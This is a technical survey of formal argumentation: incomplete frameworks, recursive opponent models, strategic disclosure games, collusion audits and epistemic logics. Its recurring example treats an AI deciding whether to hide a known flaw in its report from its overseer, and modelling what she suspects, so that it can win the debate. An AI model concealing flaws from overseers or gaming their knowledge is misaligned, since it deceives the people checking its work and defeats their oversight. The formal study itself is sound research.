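An AI may know all of an overseer's arguments but not which ones she finds stronger. In ASPIC+, some attacks fail if the attacker is weaker than its target, so an AI that is unsure of her preferences knows the arguments but not which of these attacks succeed. In *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks*, Yuste-Ginel (2026) asks what kind of framework can represent this uncertainty.

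When two arguments have opposite conclusions and the overseer prefers one, only that one defeats the other. If she ranks them equally or has no ranking between them, each defeats the other. Her four possible preferences therefore produce only three graphs, each with at least one attack. These are the three completions of a conflict whose direction is uncertain. Marking each attack separately as uncertain isn't enough, because that would also allow a graph with no attack.

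Requiring at least one of the two attacks solves this case but not every case. Suppose one premise contradicts another, and an argument builds on the second premise. Any attack that defeats the second premise also defeats the argument built on it. We therefore need a dependency of the form "if this attack is present, so is that one". This form isn't enough by itself either, because it can't handle the first case. The full set of dependencies is always enough, and Yuste-Ginel conjectures that these two forms together are too. He reports no counterexample among a substantial number of candidates, but has no proof.

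Conversely, uncertain preferences can't reproduce every framework with plain uncertain attacks. They can't reproduce a single argument that may or may not attack itself, because the overseer's ranking doesn't affect whether an argument contradicts itself. So neither formalism can reproduce everything the other can. By contrast, uncertain premises can reproduce every framework with plain uncertain arguments, and so can uncertain rules.

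### What the alternatives leave out

Each framework with completions represents a set of alternative graphs, possibly with probabilities attached. Yuste-Ginel describes this set as one agent's picture of another agent's arguments, and an AI could use it to model an overseer or a debate opponent. But each graph contains only arguments and attacks, not the other agent's beliefs about the AI or anyone else. Recursive opponent models, which the next section covers, add these beliefs explicitly.

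More dependencies wouldn't help. In the five-world model of the flawed report, the overseer has found the flaw at both v1 and v2, but only at v1 does she know that the AI had noticed it. She has the same arguments about the report, a and b, at both worlds, so both worlds correspond to the same completion. Dependencies can select any set of completions, but they can't distinguish worlds that share a completion. An incomplete framework with probabilities can therefore represent p, the AI's probability that the overseer has found the flaw, but not q, the probability that an overseer who has found it also knows that the AI had noticed it.

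Epistemic graphs also can't express a belief about a belief, but for a different reason. Their language can express "the overseer believes argument a to degree 0.6", but only arguments and combinations of arguments can appear inside p( ), so p(p(a) > 0.5) > 0.7 isn't a valid formula.

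## Opponent models in strategic argumentation

In a debate, an AI has to decide which of its arguments to disclose. Suppose it is defending its report and knows of a flaw that it can't answer and its opponent doesn't know about. If the AI states everything it knows, the flaw defeats its argument and the conclusion falls. If it leaves the flaw out, the opponent has nothing to attack the argument with, and the AI wins.

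Whether an argument works depends on what the opponent knows, so the AI needs an *opponent model*, consisting of its beliefs about which arguments the opponent has. A *recursive* opponent model also includes beliefs about what the opponent believes about the AI.

### What to disclose

*Strategic argumentation* turns this choice into a game. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) defines it with a *split argumentation framework*, which sorts the arguments into those that are common knowledge, those only the proponent has, and those only the opponent has. The players take turns moving some of their private arguments into the common set, and each move must make the common framework satisfy the mover's aim. A player who has no such move loses. The proponent's aim might be that the grounded extension contains the argument *a*, and the opponent's that it doesn't.

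Governatori and colleagues assume that each player knows only the attacks among her own arguments, but that players never disagree about whether one argument attacks another. Their model therefore can't represent the overseer in the previous section who didn't accept c as an answer to b.

How much a player has to disclose depends on who bears the burden of proof. One of the formal examples in Governatori and colleagues works well as a dispute over whether a test result is valid. Everyone can see a log that records the result, and the proponent argues from it that the result is valid. The opponent privately has two objections:

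- Somebody changed the hardware during the test. This objection is stronger than the argument from the log.
- A second log disagrees with the first. This objection is only as strong as the argument from the log, so the two cancel out.

The proponent also has an argument that would defeat the hardware objection: if the hardware changed and an engineer certified the change, the result is valid. She can't use it yet because she knows about the certificate but not about the change.

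If the opponent has to prove that the result is invalid, the second log isn't enough. She has to reveal the hardware change, which gives the proponent the missing premise, and the proponent wins. If the opponent only has to prevent the proponent from proving that the result is valid, she can mention the second log and keep quiet about the hardware, which leaves the proponent with no reply.

A player with no information about the other side can still safely follow the rule of never including an argument that she could drop and still achieve her aim on that turn. Governatori and colleagues report a proof that for every move that breaks this rule, some move that follows it does at least as well. Roughly, she loses nothing by waiting, because she can still use the extra argument later.

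But the rule doesn't require her to make the shortest move. In another of their examples, the opponent has to defeat two of the proponent's arguments. She can use a single argument E that attacks both, or two arguments that attack one each. Neither move contains anything she could drop. If she plays E, the proponent can defeat it with one argument and win. That argument isn't enough against the pair, so the longer move wins. To see this in advance, the opponent would have to know which arguments the proponent was holding back.

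### Modelling what the opponent thinks you have

Oren and Norman (2010) studied arguing with opponent models in *Arguing Using Opponent Models*. In *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation*, Rienstra, Thimm and Oren (2013) presented three ways for an agent to choose a move with a recursive opponent model. The agent can use the model directly to find its best move, add probabilities to the model, or add both probabilities and "virtual" arguments, which it doesn't know but presumes to exist.

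An example with invented numbers shows what each version adds. The AI can defend its full conclusion, which is worth 1 if it survives the debate and 0 if it doesn't. It can also retreat to a narrower claim, which is worth 0.6 and which nobody can attack. The opponent has two objections to the full conclusion but only has time to raise one:

- b, the flaw. The AI can answer this with c. If it doesn't, the judge always accepts the objection.
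- d, that the sample was too small. The AI has no answer, but the judge accepts this objection only 70% of the time.

If she thinks the AI doesn't have c, she expects b to win every time, so she raises b. The AI answers with c, and the full conclusion survives. If she thinks the AI has c, she raises d, and the conclusion survives with probability 0.3. Her arguments and the AI's are the same in both cases, and only her belief about what the AI has is different.

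A recursive model for this example has three levels:

| Level | Arguments |
|---|---|
| What the AI has | a, c |
| What the AI thinks the opponent has | b, d |
| What the AI thinks the opponent thinks the AI has | a, or a and c |

The AI works up from the last row, which it uses to find the answers the opponent expects. It then finds her best objection given those expectations, and its own best claim given that objection. This is a variant of minimax, the standard search method for two-player games, in which each player picks the move that leaves the other's best reply as weak as possible. Ordinary minimax assumes that both players see the same position, but here the AI calculates the opponent's reply from her view of the position, which may be wrong.

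If the last row contains only a, the AI defends the full conclusion and expects a value of 1. If it contains a and c, defending the full conclusion is worth only 0.3, so the AI defends the narrower claim instead. If having an argument counts as knowing it, this decision depends on a belief of depth three, like the earlier decision about whether to disclose the flaw.

**Adding probabilities.** The AI will rarely be certain about the last row. Let r be its probability that the opponent thinks it has c. The full conclusion is then worth

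(1 − r) + 0.3r = 1 − 0.7r,

which is more than 0.6 as long as r is below 4/7, or about 0.57. This is a belief hierarchy with probabilities that stops after a few levels, as in an interactive POMDP, except that the hidden facts are now the arguments each side has.

An AI can list in its opponent model only the arguments it knows itself. Without some correction, it would assume that its opponent can't think of any others. Rienstra and colleagues therefore let the AI's model of the opponent include "virtual arguments", which the AI can't identify but which interact with the ones it knows.

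In the example, the AI could add a virtual argument v that attacks c. An opponent who has such an argument will raise b whatever arguments she thinks the AI has, because she can defeat the AI's answer. If r is 0.2, the full conclusion is worth 0.86 without v. If the AI thinks there is an independent 35% chance that the opponent has some reply to c, the value falls to 0.65 × 0.86, or about 0.56, and the AI should make the narrower claim.

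A virtual argument has a place in the graph but no content, so the AI can't prepare an answer to it. It can only choose a claim that depends less on c. Rienstra and colleagues describe this as adding "a primitive notion of risk". The AI still needs a source for the 35%, and an obvious one would be a record of how often earlier opponents surprised it.

Rienstra and colleagues implemented the three models and found that the more expressive ones improved an agent's performance in a dialogue. This suggests that the extra levels and probabilities can be worth having when the model is reasonably accurate. But a badly wrong model can do harm. If the AI in the example is certain that the opponent doesn't suspect c, but she does, it averages 0.3 when it could have averaged 0.6.

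### Learning and planning with less nesting

An opponent model might cover an opponent's beliefs, abilities, preferences, objectives and strategy, most of which the opponent has reason to conceal. *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues* (Hadjinikolis et al.) uses experience from earlier dialogues to extend an agent's existing model with information that is likely to be related to what the model already contains. For example, if 30 of the 40 earlier opponents who raised argument b also raised argument d, an AI that hears b from a new opponent could add d to its model of that opponent with a probability of 0.75.

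The exact calculation becomes exponentially harder as the amount of related information grows. Hadjinikolis et al. therefore estimate the likelihoods by Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random samples instead of going through every combination.

Another method is to estimate an opponent's beliefs and derive her arguments from them, so that arguments resting on the same evidence are added to the opponent model or removed from it together.

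The AI also has to revise its opponent model as the debate goes on. *Reasons and options for updating an opponent model in persuasion dialogues* (Black and Hunter, 2015) addresses this problem. When an opponent states an argument, she clearly has it, but her omissions are harder to interpret. An opponent who raises d instead of b may not know about b, or she may be withholding it because she suspects that the AI has c. To include the second explanation, the model has to cover her beliefs about the AI's arguments as well as the arguments she has.

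Some methods skip the opponent's beliefs and predict only her behaviour. If she chooses her replies with fixed probabilities, the AI can treat the debate as a *Markov decision process*, which is like a POMDP except that the agent can see the state. Versions with *mixed observability* hide part of the state, such as the arguments the opponent hasn't stated. Suppose opponents raise b in 60% of debates and d in 40%. The full conclusion is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, so the AI should defend it.

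This works well as long as new opponents behave like the earlier ones. Debaters often don't play optimally, so their habits can be a better guide than a calculation of what they ought to do. But those habits may depend on what opponents have heard about the AI. If the AI answers b with c in many public debates, later opponents will learn to raise d, and the value of the full conclusion will fall from 0.72 towards 0.3.

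An AI that can't predict the opponent's choices can look for a strategy that works whatever she says. It still needs probabilities for which arguments she has, but for each possible set it assumes that she will make the most damaging choice. Suppose the AI knows that the opponent has b and thinks there is a 50% chance that she also has d. Arguing for the full conclusion is worth 1 if she has only b, and at least 0.3 if she has both. The guaranteed average is therefore 0.65, which is better than the narrower claim would get. If the AI is certain that she has both, the guarantee falls to 0.3 and it makes the narrower claim instead.

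Planning for the worst case is much simpler than using a recursive model because it needs only single-level uncertainty. It also protects the AI if it is wrong about what the opponent thinks. However, the AI will sometimes retreat from an opponent who doesn't know the AI has c and would have raised b.

The uncertainty can also concern the judge. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) describes earlier game models in which a side's chance of success depends on a third party, such as a judge or an audience, whose attitude to the arguments is uncertain. The 70% chance that the judge accepts d is a simple example of such uncertainty.

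Finally, both players may be unsure about the graph itself. In the argument game for the grounded rule, the players take turns attacking each other's last argument, and a player with no move left loses. When both players know the graph, the game is *adequate*, meaning that the proponent can force a win exactly when her argument is in the grounded extension. *Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games*, by Grossi and van der Hoek, examines how uncertainty about the graph affects adequacy.

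Adequacy could fail if a debater misses an attack. In the chain where c attacks b and b attacks a, the grounded extension contains a. But if the proponent doesn't realise that c answers b, she has no reply to b and loses. If c is removed, a is no longer in the grounded extension, but the proponent still wins if the opponent doesn't realise that b attacks a. A judge who only sees who won would be wrong about the conclusion in both cases. To interpret the result, the judge needs to know something about what the debaters knew.

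### How hard it is to find a move

The examples so far have had only a few arguments, but a player with thirty private arguments can choose from about a billion sets of them. Governatori and colleagues collect results on how hard it is to decide whether any of these sets achieves the player's aim on the current turn. In this problem, the player doesn't look ahead to what the opponent might say next.

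Even this is NP-complete under the grounded rule, although a program can quickly check whether a given set works. The proof that Governatori and colleagues outline for arguments built from rules uses 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether we can make a list of conditions true together, where each condition has a form such as "x or not-y or z". The construction has three parts:

1. The player's private rules let her assert x or not-x, y or not-y, and so on.
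2. Public rules establish each condition from any one of its parts.
3. A further public rule establishes the disputed conclusion from all the conditions together.

If the player asserts both x and not-x, the two assertions cancel out, so she has to choose one. She has a winning move exactly when some combination of choices makes every condition true. A fast general method for finding winning moves would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

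Governatori and colleagues show that any game with private rules is equivalent to one where all the rules are public and only the facts are private, as in a dispute over whether a company followed known regulations. Making the rules public therefore doesn't help. For each private rule, they add a public rule that applies only if a new fact is stated, and make that fact private.

Under the other acceptance rules, a framework can have several extensions, so the difficulty also depends on what counts as success. Governatori and colleagues compare some possible aims to legal standards of proof. Each problem in the table is complete for the class shown.

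| The proponent wants her argument to be … | Similar legal standard | Grounded | Stable | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepted in some extension | a scintilla of evidence | NP | NP | NP |
| accepted in some and rejected in none | beyond a reasonable doubt | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ |
| accepted in every extension | beyond any doubt | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | Σ₃ᵖ |
| accepted in more extensions than not | preponderance of the evidence | NP | NP^PP | NP^PP |

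The first and third rows match two rows of the earlier table for incomplete frameworks, because the player's private arguments act as the uncertain elements and she picks the completion.

The last row differs because the player has to compare numbers of extensions. PP is a class of problems about whether more than half of the possibilities pass a quick check. NP^PP contains every other class in the table, so the "more likely than not" standard gives the hardest problem in the table. Under the grounded rule there is only one extension, so the choice of standard makes no difference.

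### Knowing the other side's arguments

A player can do better by finding out her opponent's private arguments. Governatori and colleagues call this espionage. If she learns all of them, she can look for a *winning strategy*, a plan that wins whatever the opponent does. Deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete for every aim and acceptance rule in the table. The difficulty comes from having to plan a response to every move the opponent could make, rather than from interpreting the graph, since the framework in the proof has only one extension, which is the same under every rule.

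Governatori and colleagues conclude that these games are *resistant* to espionage, meaning that exploiting the stolen information is computationally harder than playing honestly. This protection is weak. The spy's problem is harder only because she is trying to find a complete plan, while an honest player looks for a move that works now. If the spy can't find a plan, she can still play as an honest player would and use what she has learned to avoid an obvious trap.

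Even an AI that knows exactly which arguments its opponent has, as a spy would, may find it very hard to work out a strategy that is sure to win. A recursive model can reduce the work, because an AI that can predict the opponent's reply doesn't have to prepare for all the others. Its strategy then depends on that prediction being right.

### Debaters who lose on purpose

Strategic argumentation also assumes that both players are trying to win. Governatori and colleagues point out that an agent who argues for a client, whether human or software, may have other incentives. Two players who collude can agree on a winner and then try to make the debate look normal.

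Some collusion is easy to spot. In one example, the opponent states an unnecessary argument that blocks her own best reply on the next turn. An auditor can catch this by forbidding unnecessary arguments, which doesn't disadvantage honest players.

However, no set of fair rules can catch every case. Suppose the opponent can attack argument a with either of two arguments, and the proponent has an answer to only one. An honest opponent doesn't know which, so she may choose the losing attack by bad luck, while a colluding opponent would choose it deliberately. An auditor can't forbid that attack, because in another game it would be the winning one. The two opponents make the same move and differ only in what they know about the proponent's arguments.

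Governatori and colleagues therefore fall back on computational difficulty. Under the grounded and stable rules, if players may not include unnecessary arguments, finding a fixed game that passes the audit is harder in the worst case than playing honestly. This holds for all the aims above if some widely believed conjectures about complexity classes are true. The difficulty would not stop two debaters with ten arguments each, because they could search through the possible games.

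## Epistemic logics in which the facts are arguments

A recursive opponent model has one row for each level of belief, so a modeller has to decide in advance how many levels to include. A possible-worlds model covers every level at once. To use one for a debate, we only need to change its basic facts. In the flawed report example, a basic fact was "the report has a flaw". It could instead be "the overseer has argument b" or "argument c attacks argument b". We can apply knowledge operators to these facts as usual and nest the operators to any depth.

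### Who has which argument

*Building an epistemic logic for argumentation* (François Schwarzentruber, Srdjan Vesic and Tjitze Rienstra, 2012) proposes three languages for this kind of logic. The simplest has basic facts of the form "agent i has argument x". As Proietti and Yuste-Ginel restate it in *Persuasive Argumentation and Epistemic Attitudes*, a model contains a set of worlds, a relation between worlds for each agent, and a list of the arguments each agent has at each world. The attacks are the same at every world, and anyone who has two arguments can see whether one attacks the other. The second language instead describes a separate graph of arguments and attacks at each world. The third can also mix statements about attacks with statements about beliefs.

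The simplest version places two conditions on the models:

1. An agent knows which arguments it has and which it lacks.
2. An agent that lacks an argument believes that nobody else has it either.

The second condition is there because people who have never thought of an argument can't wonder whether somebody else has. But suppose the AI has c and the overseer doesn't. In every world she considers possible, the AI lacks c, so the actual world isn't one of them, and she is wrong about the AI's arguments rather than merely uninformed. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel prove that an agent's relation can't be reflexive if somebody else has an argument that the agent lacks. In S5 every relation is reflexive, so all agents would have the same arguments. A debate between agents with different arguments therefore needs a logic of belief.

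The second condition also rules out suspicion. In the five-world model of the flawed report, the overseer at v3 has found nothing but considers it possible that the AI has noticed a flaw. If noticing the flaw means having argument b, that model violates the condition. The survey *Formal Argumentation and Modal Logic* (Chesñevar, Dix and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats both conditions as optional.

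In an example from Proietti and Yuste-Ginel, a detective questions a murder suspect, who wants her to accept that he is innocent (a). Witnesses saw him near the scene with a bloody knife (b). He could reply that he has a twin brother in the city (c), or that he works at a nearby butcher's shop (d). Each reply can be rebutted, c because the twin was in Venice that night (f) and d because the butcher fired the suspect a week ago (e). The suspect knows of all six arguments, while the detective knows of only a, b and e.

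The suspect believes that the detective has only a and b, so both replies look equally good to him. In fact, mentioning the twin would make her accept that he is innocent, but she already has an answer to the job. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel therefore distinguish between a statement that persuades the listener and one that would persuade her if the speaker were right about which arguments she has. The detective is also wrong about the suspect, because she hasn't thought of either reply and so, by the second condition, believes that he has none.

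When somebody states an argument, the logic adds it to every agent's list at every world. A public announcement of a fact instead deletes worlds. If the suspect's reply counted as an announcement that he has c, it would delete every world where he lacks c. The detective considers only such worlds possible, so she would be left with no coherent beliefs.

Adding the argument everywhere avoids this, but this simple update leaves out anything else the listener might infer about the speaker. For example, if an AI tells its overseer that the conclusion doesn't depend on a certain step, she might infer that the AI had noticed the flaw in that step.

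Proietti and Yuste-Ginel also prove *completeness*, meaning that their axioms are enough to derive every statement that is true in all models of this kind. Two of the axioms express the conditions above. Others allow any statement about the effects of stating an argument to be rewritten as one that doesn't mention those effects. For example, an agent will believe p after somebody states x exactly when the agent already believes that p will be true after somebody states x. Someone can therefore check a planned disclosure by translating it into a question about the agents' present beliefs.

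### Arguments found in private

A debater can also gain an argument without telling anyone. Proietti and Yuste Ginel (2021) cover such cases in *Dynamic epistemic logics for abstract argumentation*, which builds a logic in three layers:

- Propositional logic describes the state of a debate, including which arguments each agent has and whether each agent accepts them.
- Epistemic logic adds what agents believe about that state, including what they believe about each other.
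- Event models with postconditions describe how events change both the arguments and the beliefs.

The paper proves completeness theorems for several versions of the logic. The logic's basic facts include which arguments each agent has and which arguments attack which, so agents can be unsure about both.

Chesñevar and colleagues mention a debater who privately searches for a counterargument. Suppose an AI and its opponent have stated arguments a and b, respectively. The AI then looks for an answer to b and finds c, while the opponent is unaware of the search. The event model has two events, "finds c" and "nothing happens". The postcondition of "finds c" adds c to the AI's arguments. The AI can tell the events apart, but the opponent considers only "nothing happens" possible. The update turns the model's one world into two.

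| World | The AI has | The opponent has | The AI considers possible | The opponent considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c found | a, b, c | a, b | c found | nothing found |
| nothing found | a, b | a, b | nothing found | nothing found |

In the world where the AI has found c, the opponent believes that it hasn't, and the AI knows that she believes this. In the previous section, the modeller had to enter such a belief by hand as the last row of the AI's opponent model. Here the belief follows from a description of what happened and who noticed.

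The opponent could also suspect that the AI is searching. She would then consider both events possible and be unsure whether the AI has an answer. To allow this, the modeller has to drop the condition that an agent who lacks an argument believes nobody has it.

The logic also has to express which arguments are accepted. Propositional formulas are enough for a finite set of arguments, but they can become very long. Under the preferred rule, for example, a formula has to state that no larger set qualifies, and Chesñevar and colleagues note that its length can grow exponentially with the number of arguments. Yuste-Ginel's doctoral dissertation avoids this by adding an operator that ranges over sets of arguments, which allows all the standard acceptance rules to be written as formulas of manageable length.

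### Older formalisms as special cases

Several of the formalisms from earlier sections are restricted versions of these models. To show this, we translate each framework into a model so that questions about the framework become questions about which formulas are true in the model.

Each completion of an incomplete argumentation framework becomes a world. Suppose again that the AI doesn't know whether the overseer will treat c as an answer to b. The AI then considers two worlds possible, one with the attack from c to b and one without it. An argument is necessarily accepted if the AI believes that it is accepted, and possibly accepted if the AI doesn't rule this out. The translation uses only one agent's accessibility relation, so the overseer has arguments in this model but no beliefs about the AI.

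The reverse translation doesn't always work, because some sets of worlds don't match the completions of any incomplete framework. What, then, is special about the sets that do? Herzig and Yuste-Ginel answered this question in 2021 in *On the Epistemic Logic of Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*. According to Chesñevar and colleagues, the resulting logic has two central axioms. One is D, which requires beliefs to be consistent. The other is

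if □(l₁ or l₂ or … or lₙ), then □l₁ or □l₂ or … or □lₙ,

where □ means "the agent believes that". Each l is a basic statement, such as "the overseer has b", or the negation of one, and the list never contains both a statement and its negation. So an agent can't believe that one of several such statements is true without believing a particular one of them.

This axiom fails in an ordinary case described earlier. If the overseer could only have learned c along with b, the AI believes that she either lacks c or has b, but it believes neither that she lacks c nor that she has b. The dependency "if c is present, so is b" was needed to represent this belief. Chesñevar and colleagues find the axiom hard to justify except by how much easier it makes the computation.

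Control argumentation frameworks, in which the AI can choose extra arguments to present, can also be translated into epistemic logic. Presenting a control argument becomes a public disclosure that adds it to everyone's list. The translation shows that the standard version assumes the AI always knows how the overseer will perceive the attacks that come with its new argument. An AI that isn't sure whether she will accept c as an answer therefore needs a more general model.

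Recursive opponent models use more of the logic, because they include the opponent's beliefs about the AI. The version without probabilities translates fully into the logic, and Chesñevar and colleagues describe such models as "EA models in disguise" (EA is short for "epistemic-argumentative"). The logic can't fully express the versions with probabilities. It can represent an AI that is unsure whether the opponent suspects it of having c, but not one that considers this 20% likely.

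Some researchers, including Herzig and Yuste-Ginel, have also used a logic of programs instead of beliefs. In the *dynamic logic of propositional assignments*, programs make basic statements true or false. A program that makes each uncertain attack either present or absent can produce every completion, and the logic can then express what holds after every run or after some run. This approach handles the same questions about incomplete frameworks, but it does not represent whose uncertainty it is.

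### Who knows about which attack

All these agents may lack some arguments, whereas Herzig and Yuste Ginel consider agents who have all the arguments but may not see how they conflict. People often leave premises unstated, and a listener who doesn't know them may not realise that one argument answers another. A reasoner with limited skill can also miss a conflict between two fully stated arguments. For example, an overseer might have a, b and c without noticing that c answers b.

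In their framework, each agent has a *view*, which is the set of attacks the agent knows about. Let R be the set of actual attacks. There are three kinds of view:

- The *first-order view* Rⁱ contains the attacks that agent i knows about.
- The *second-order view* (Rⁱ)ʲ contains the attacks that agent j knows that agent i knows about.
- The *public view* contains the attacks that are common knowledge.

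Four conditions connect these sets of attacks. Every attack in a first-order view is an actual attack, because nobody can know a falsehood. If j knows that i knows about an attack, both know about it. Each agent knows which attacks it knows about, so (Rⁱ)ⁱ equals Rⁱ. Every attack in the public view is also in every first-order and second-order view.

Who is winning depends on the public view. An argument is in a public stable extension exactly when no argument in that extension publicly attacks it. So when a debate starts with no public attacks, every argument is in the extension. Herzig and Yuste Ginel considered accepting an argument only when everyone knows that it has no successful attacker. But then no argument could ever be accepted, because a new attack might always come up later.

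### The mask debate

Herzig and Yuste Ginel's example is a debate about public health during the COVID-19 pandemic. It has five arguments:

- a: everyone should wear a surgical mask or something better.
- b: surgical masks are in short supply.
- c: people can make their own masks instead.
- b′: a surgical mask doesn't protect its wearer from infection.
- c′: a surgical mask protects other people from its wearer.

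Arguments b and b′ both attack a. Argument c attacks b, and c′ attacks b′. The formula r(x,y) means "x attacks y", K₁ and K₂ stand for what agents 1 and 2 know, and C stands for common knowledge. Agent 1 knows about all four attacks, and agent 2 knows only that c attacks b. Agent 1 also knows that agent 2 knows about this attack.

| View | Attacks it contains | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's view | (b,a), (c,b), (b′,a), (c′,b′) | K₁r(x,y) for each |
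| Agent 2's view | (c,b) | K₂r(c,b) |
| Agent 1's view of agent 2's view | (c,b) | K₁K₂r(c,b) |
| Public view | none | ¬C r(x,y) for every pair |

An attack missing from agent 2's view becomes ¬K₂r(x,y), "agent 2 doesn't know that x attacks y", rather than K₂¬r(x,y), "agent 2 knows that x doesn't attack y", because he may still learn about the attack. The example works whether agent 2's view of agent 1's view contains (c,b) or nothing.

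Describing the debate fully means listing, for every pair of arguments, whether the first actually attacks the second, whether each agent knows about the attack, and whether the attack belongs to each of the other views. With five arguments and two agents, this takes 200 short statements, whose conjunction is θ. Herzig and Yuste Ginel's first result is that an attack belongs to a view exactly when the matching formula follows from θ in S5. They leave the proofs of their results to Yuste Ginel's dissertation.

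Agent 1 wants the public to reject a. Her aim is dishonest because she knows that c attacks b and c′ attacks b′, so by her own view a should be accepted. She can announce only attacks she knows about, and each announcement adds the attack to everyone's views. She can open in two ways.

If agent 1 opens by announcing that b attacks a, agent 2 can reply that c attacks b. The public view is then {(b,a), (c,b)}. Its only stable extension is {a, c, b′, c′}, so a is accepted again and b is rejected.

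If agent 1 opens by announcing that b′ attacks a, the public view is {(b′,a)}. Its only stable extension is {b, b′, c, c′}, so a is out. Agent 2 could still announce that c attacks b, but this would remove only b, and b′ would still defeat a. Announcing that c′ attacks b′ would reinstate a, but agent 2 doesn't know about that attack.

Agent 1 can predict the outcome of the first exchange because she knows that agent 2 has the reply. In the logic of public announcements, the following formula is a consequence of θ:

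K₁⟨K₁r(b,a)!⟩⟨K₂r(c,b)!⟩(Stable → in(a) and not in(b)).

Here ⟨F!⟩G means that F is true, and so can be truthfully announced, and that G is true after the announcement. "Stable" is a formula for the public stable extensions. So agent 1 knows that she can announce the attack from b and that agent 2 can then announce the attack from c, leaving a in and b out. She therefore does better to open with b′.

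If agent 1 opens with b, she could still defeat a by bringing up b′ on her next turn, so the wasted announcement matters only if she has few turns. The example is more troubling for a judge. Agent 1 says nothing false, yet she wins against a claim she considers correct because the other side doesn't know the answer to her objection.

### What the views leave out

The mask debate needs only second-order views, the highest level the basic framework represents. But an AI needs a third-order view to represent whether its opponent knows that the AI has seen an attack. Adding a separate set of attacks for each further level would make the description infinite.

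Herzig and Yuste Ginel sketch a solution that uses an S5 possible-worlds model directly. Each world specifies which attacks hold, and the model determines the views of every order. For example, a third-order view contains the attacks for which a formula such as K₁K₂K₁r(x,y) is true at the actual world. The four conditions on views then hold automatically. Announcing an attack deletes the worlds where the speaker doesn't know about it.

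The basic framework also can't represent uncertainty. For example, the attack (c′,b′) is missing from agent 1's view of agent 2's view. She may know that he is unaware of the attack, and then opening with b′ is sure to work. Or she may not know whether he is aware of it, and then opening with b′ might fail. Herzig and Yuste Ginel propose four new sets of attacks to distinguish such cases.

| Uncertain attacks | Formula |
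|---|---|
| Agent i doesn't know whether the attack holds | ¬Kᵢr and ¬Kᵢ¬r |
| Agent j knows that agent i doesn't know whether it holds | Kⱼ(¬Kᵢr and ¬Kᵢ¬r) |
| Agent j doesn't know whether agent i knows that it holds | ¬KⱼKᵢr and ¬Kⱼ¬Kᵢr |
| Agent j doesn't know whether agent i knows whether it holds | ¬Kⱼ(Kᵢr or Kᵢ¬r) and ¬Kⱼ¬(Kᵢr or Kᵢ¬r) |

Here j is agent 1, i is agent 2, and r is the attack from c′ to b′. If the formula in the second row is true, agent 1 knows that agent 2 can't answer b′. If the formula in the third row is true, she has to take a risk. The last two rows are equivalent in this example. Agent 1 knows that the attack holds, so she knows that agent 2 can't know the opposite and that he knows whether it holds only if he knows that it does. The two rows are not equivalent when agent 1 is unsure whether the attack holds.

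A usable framework would also need rules for how these sets fit together. Herzig and Yuste Ginel give the example that if agent i considers it possible that agent j knows about an attack, then i must consider the attack itself possible.

The models in the 2025 survey by Chesñevar and colleagues already allow beliefs of any depth and attacks that differ from world to world, so they can express all four kinds of uncertainty. The survey doesn't present a finished version of the more compact framework, with sets of attacks and a full list of rules for them. Extending that framework from knowledge to belief would also take more work, because its agents can be ignorant of an attack but never wrong about one. It can't represent an overseer who is convinced that c doesn't answer b when it does. An agent who could be wrong would also need a way to revise her beliefs when the debate contradicts them.

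### Beliefs about what to accept

Chiaki Sakama and Tran Cao Son's *epistemic argumentation frameworks*, introduced in 2019, instead combine an ordinary graph with a constraint on what an agent believes about which arguments are accepted. For example, if a and b attack each other, the graph has two stable extensions, {a} and {b}. The constraint "the agent believes that a is accepted" leaves only {a}. Their framework has a richer logical language than Herzig and Yuste Ginel's, but it doesn't model multiple agents or how a debate unfolds.

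Gianvincenzo Alfano and co-authors published a related framework in 2023. Chesñevar and colleagues list translating both frameworks into possible-worlds models as an open problem. They expect it to be possible because of how hard the frameworks' main reasoning problems are.

### Tying arguments to what agents know

Wang and Fujieda (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Static Knowledge vs. Dynamic Argumentation*, which is that earlier logics keep knowledge and arguments in separate layers that can vary independently. A modeller could, for instance, give the AI the argument that the report has a flaw and also stipulate that the AI knows it has none. But in real debates, honest people argue for what they believe, and we learn what others believe largely from what they argue.

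Wang and Fujieda therefore define an argument as a non-empty set of possible worlds, which amounts to the claim that the actual world is in the set. An agent can use an argument if the set contains every world the agent considers possible, that is, if the agent knows the claim is true. Each attack concerns a particular basic fact p. An argument that settles whether p is true attacks any argument that settles it the other way or leaves it open.

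In the three-world model of the flawed report, w2 is the world where the overseer has missed the flaw. At w2, the AI considers w1 and w2 possible, so it can use the argument {w1, w2}, "the report has a flaw". The overseer considers w2 and w3 possible, so she can use {w2, w3}, "the overseer has not found a flaw". Each argument attacks the other on the question the other leaves open. The AI's attacks hers on whether there is a flaw, and hers attacks the AI's on whether she has found one.

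Wang and Fujieda also construct possible worlds from a given set of arguments, where a world is roughly a largest set of compatible arguments. They prove a duality theorem on how the truth of formulas carries over between the two kinds of model.

Some epistemic logics link knowledge to argument by giving each agent every argument that follows from its information, which makes the agent logically omniscient. Logics that list each agent's arguments separately avoid this, but the modeller has to decide which arguments each agent has missed.

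## When one level of uncertainty is enough and when it is not

A possible-worlds model can represent everything that a set of completions can, and more, but it takes more work to build and use. The extra work is worthwhile only if the model can change what the AI should do.

### Two models with the same graphs

In the three-world model of the flawed report, the overseer has found the flaw at w1 and missed it at w2, and at w3 there is no flaw. The AI always knows whether there is one. Now add two worlds in which it doesn't:

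- w4: the report has a flaw, but the AI doesn't know whether it has one.
- w5: the report has no flaw, but the AI doesn't know this either.

The AI can't tell w4 from w5, and an overseer who has found nothing can't tell w2, w3, w4 and w5 apart. In the earlier model with worlds v1 to v5, an overseer who had found the flaw could doubt whether the AI had noticed it. Here the overseer with doubts has found nothing.

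Suppose w2 is the actual world.

| Statement | Three worlds | Five worlds |
|---|---|---|
| The AI knows b | true | true |
| The overseer knows b | false | false |
| The AI knows whether the overseer knows b | false | false |
| The overseer knows that the AI knows whether there is a flaw | true | false |
| The AI knows that the overseer knows that the AI knows whether there is a flaw | true | false |

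In both models the AI considers only w1 and w2 possible, so it has the same information about the flaw and about whether the overseer has found it. The new worlds matter only because the overseer can't rule them out.

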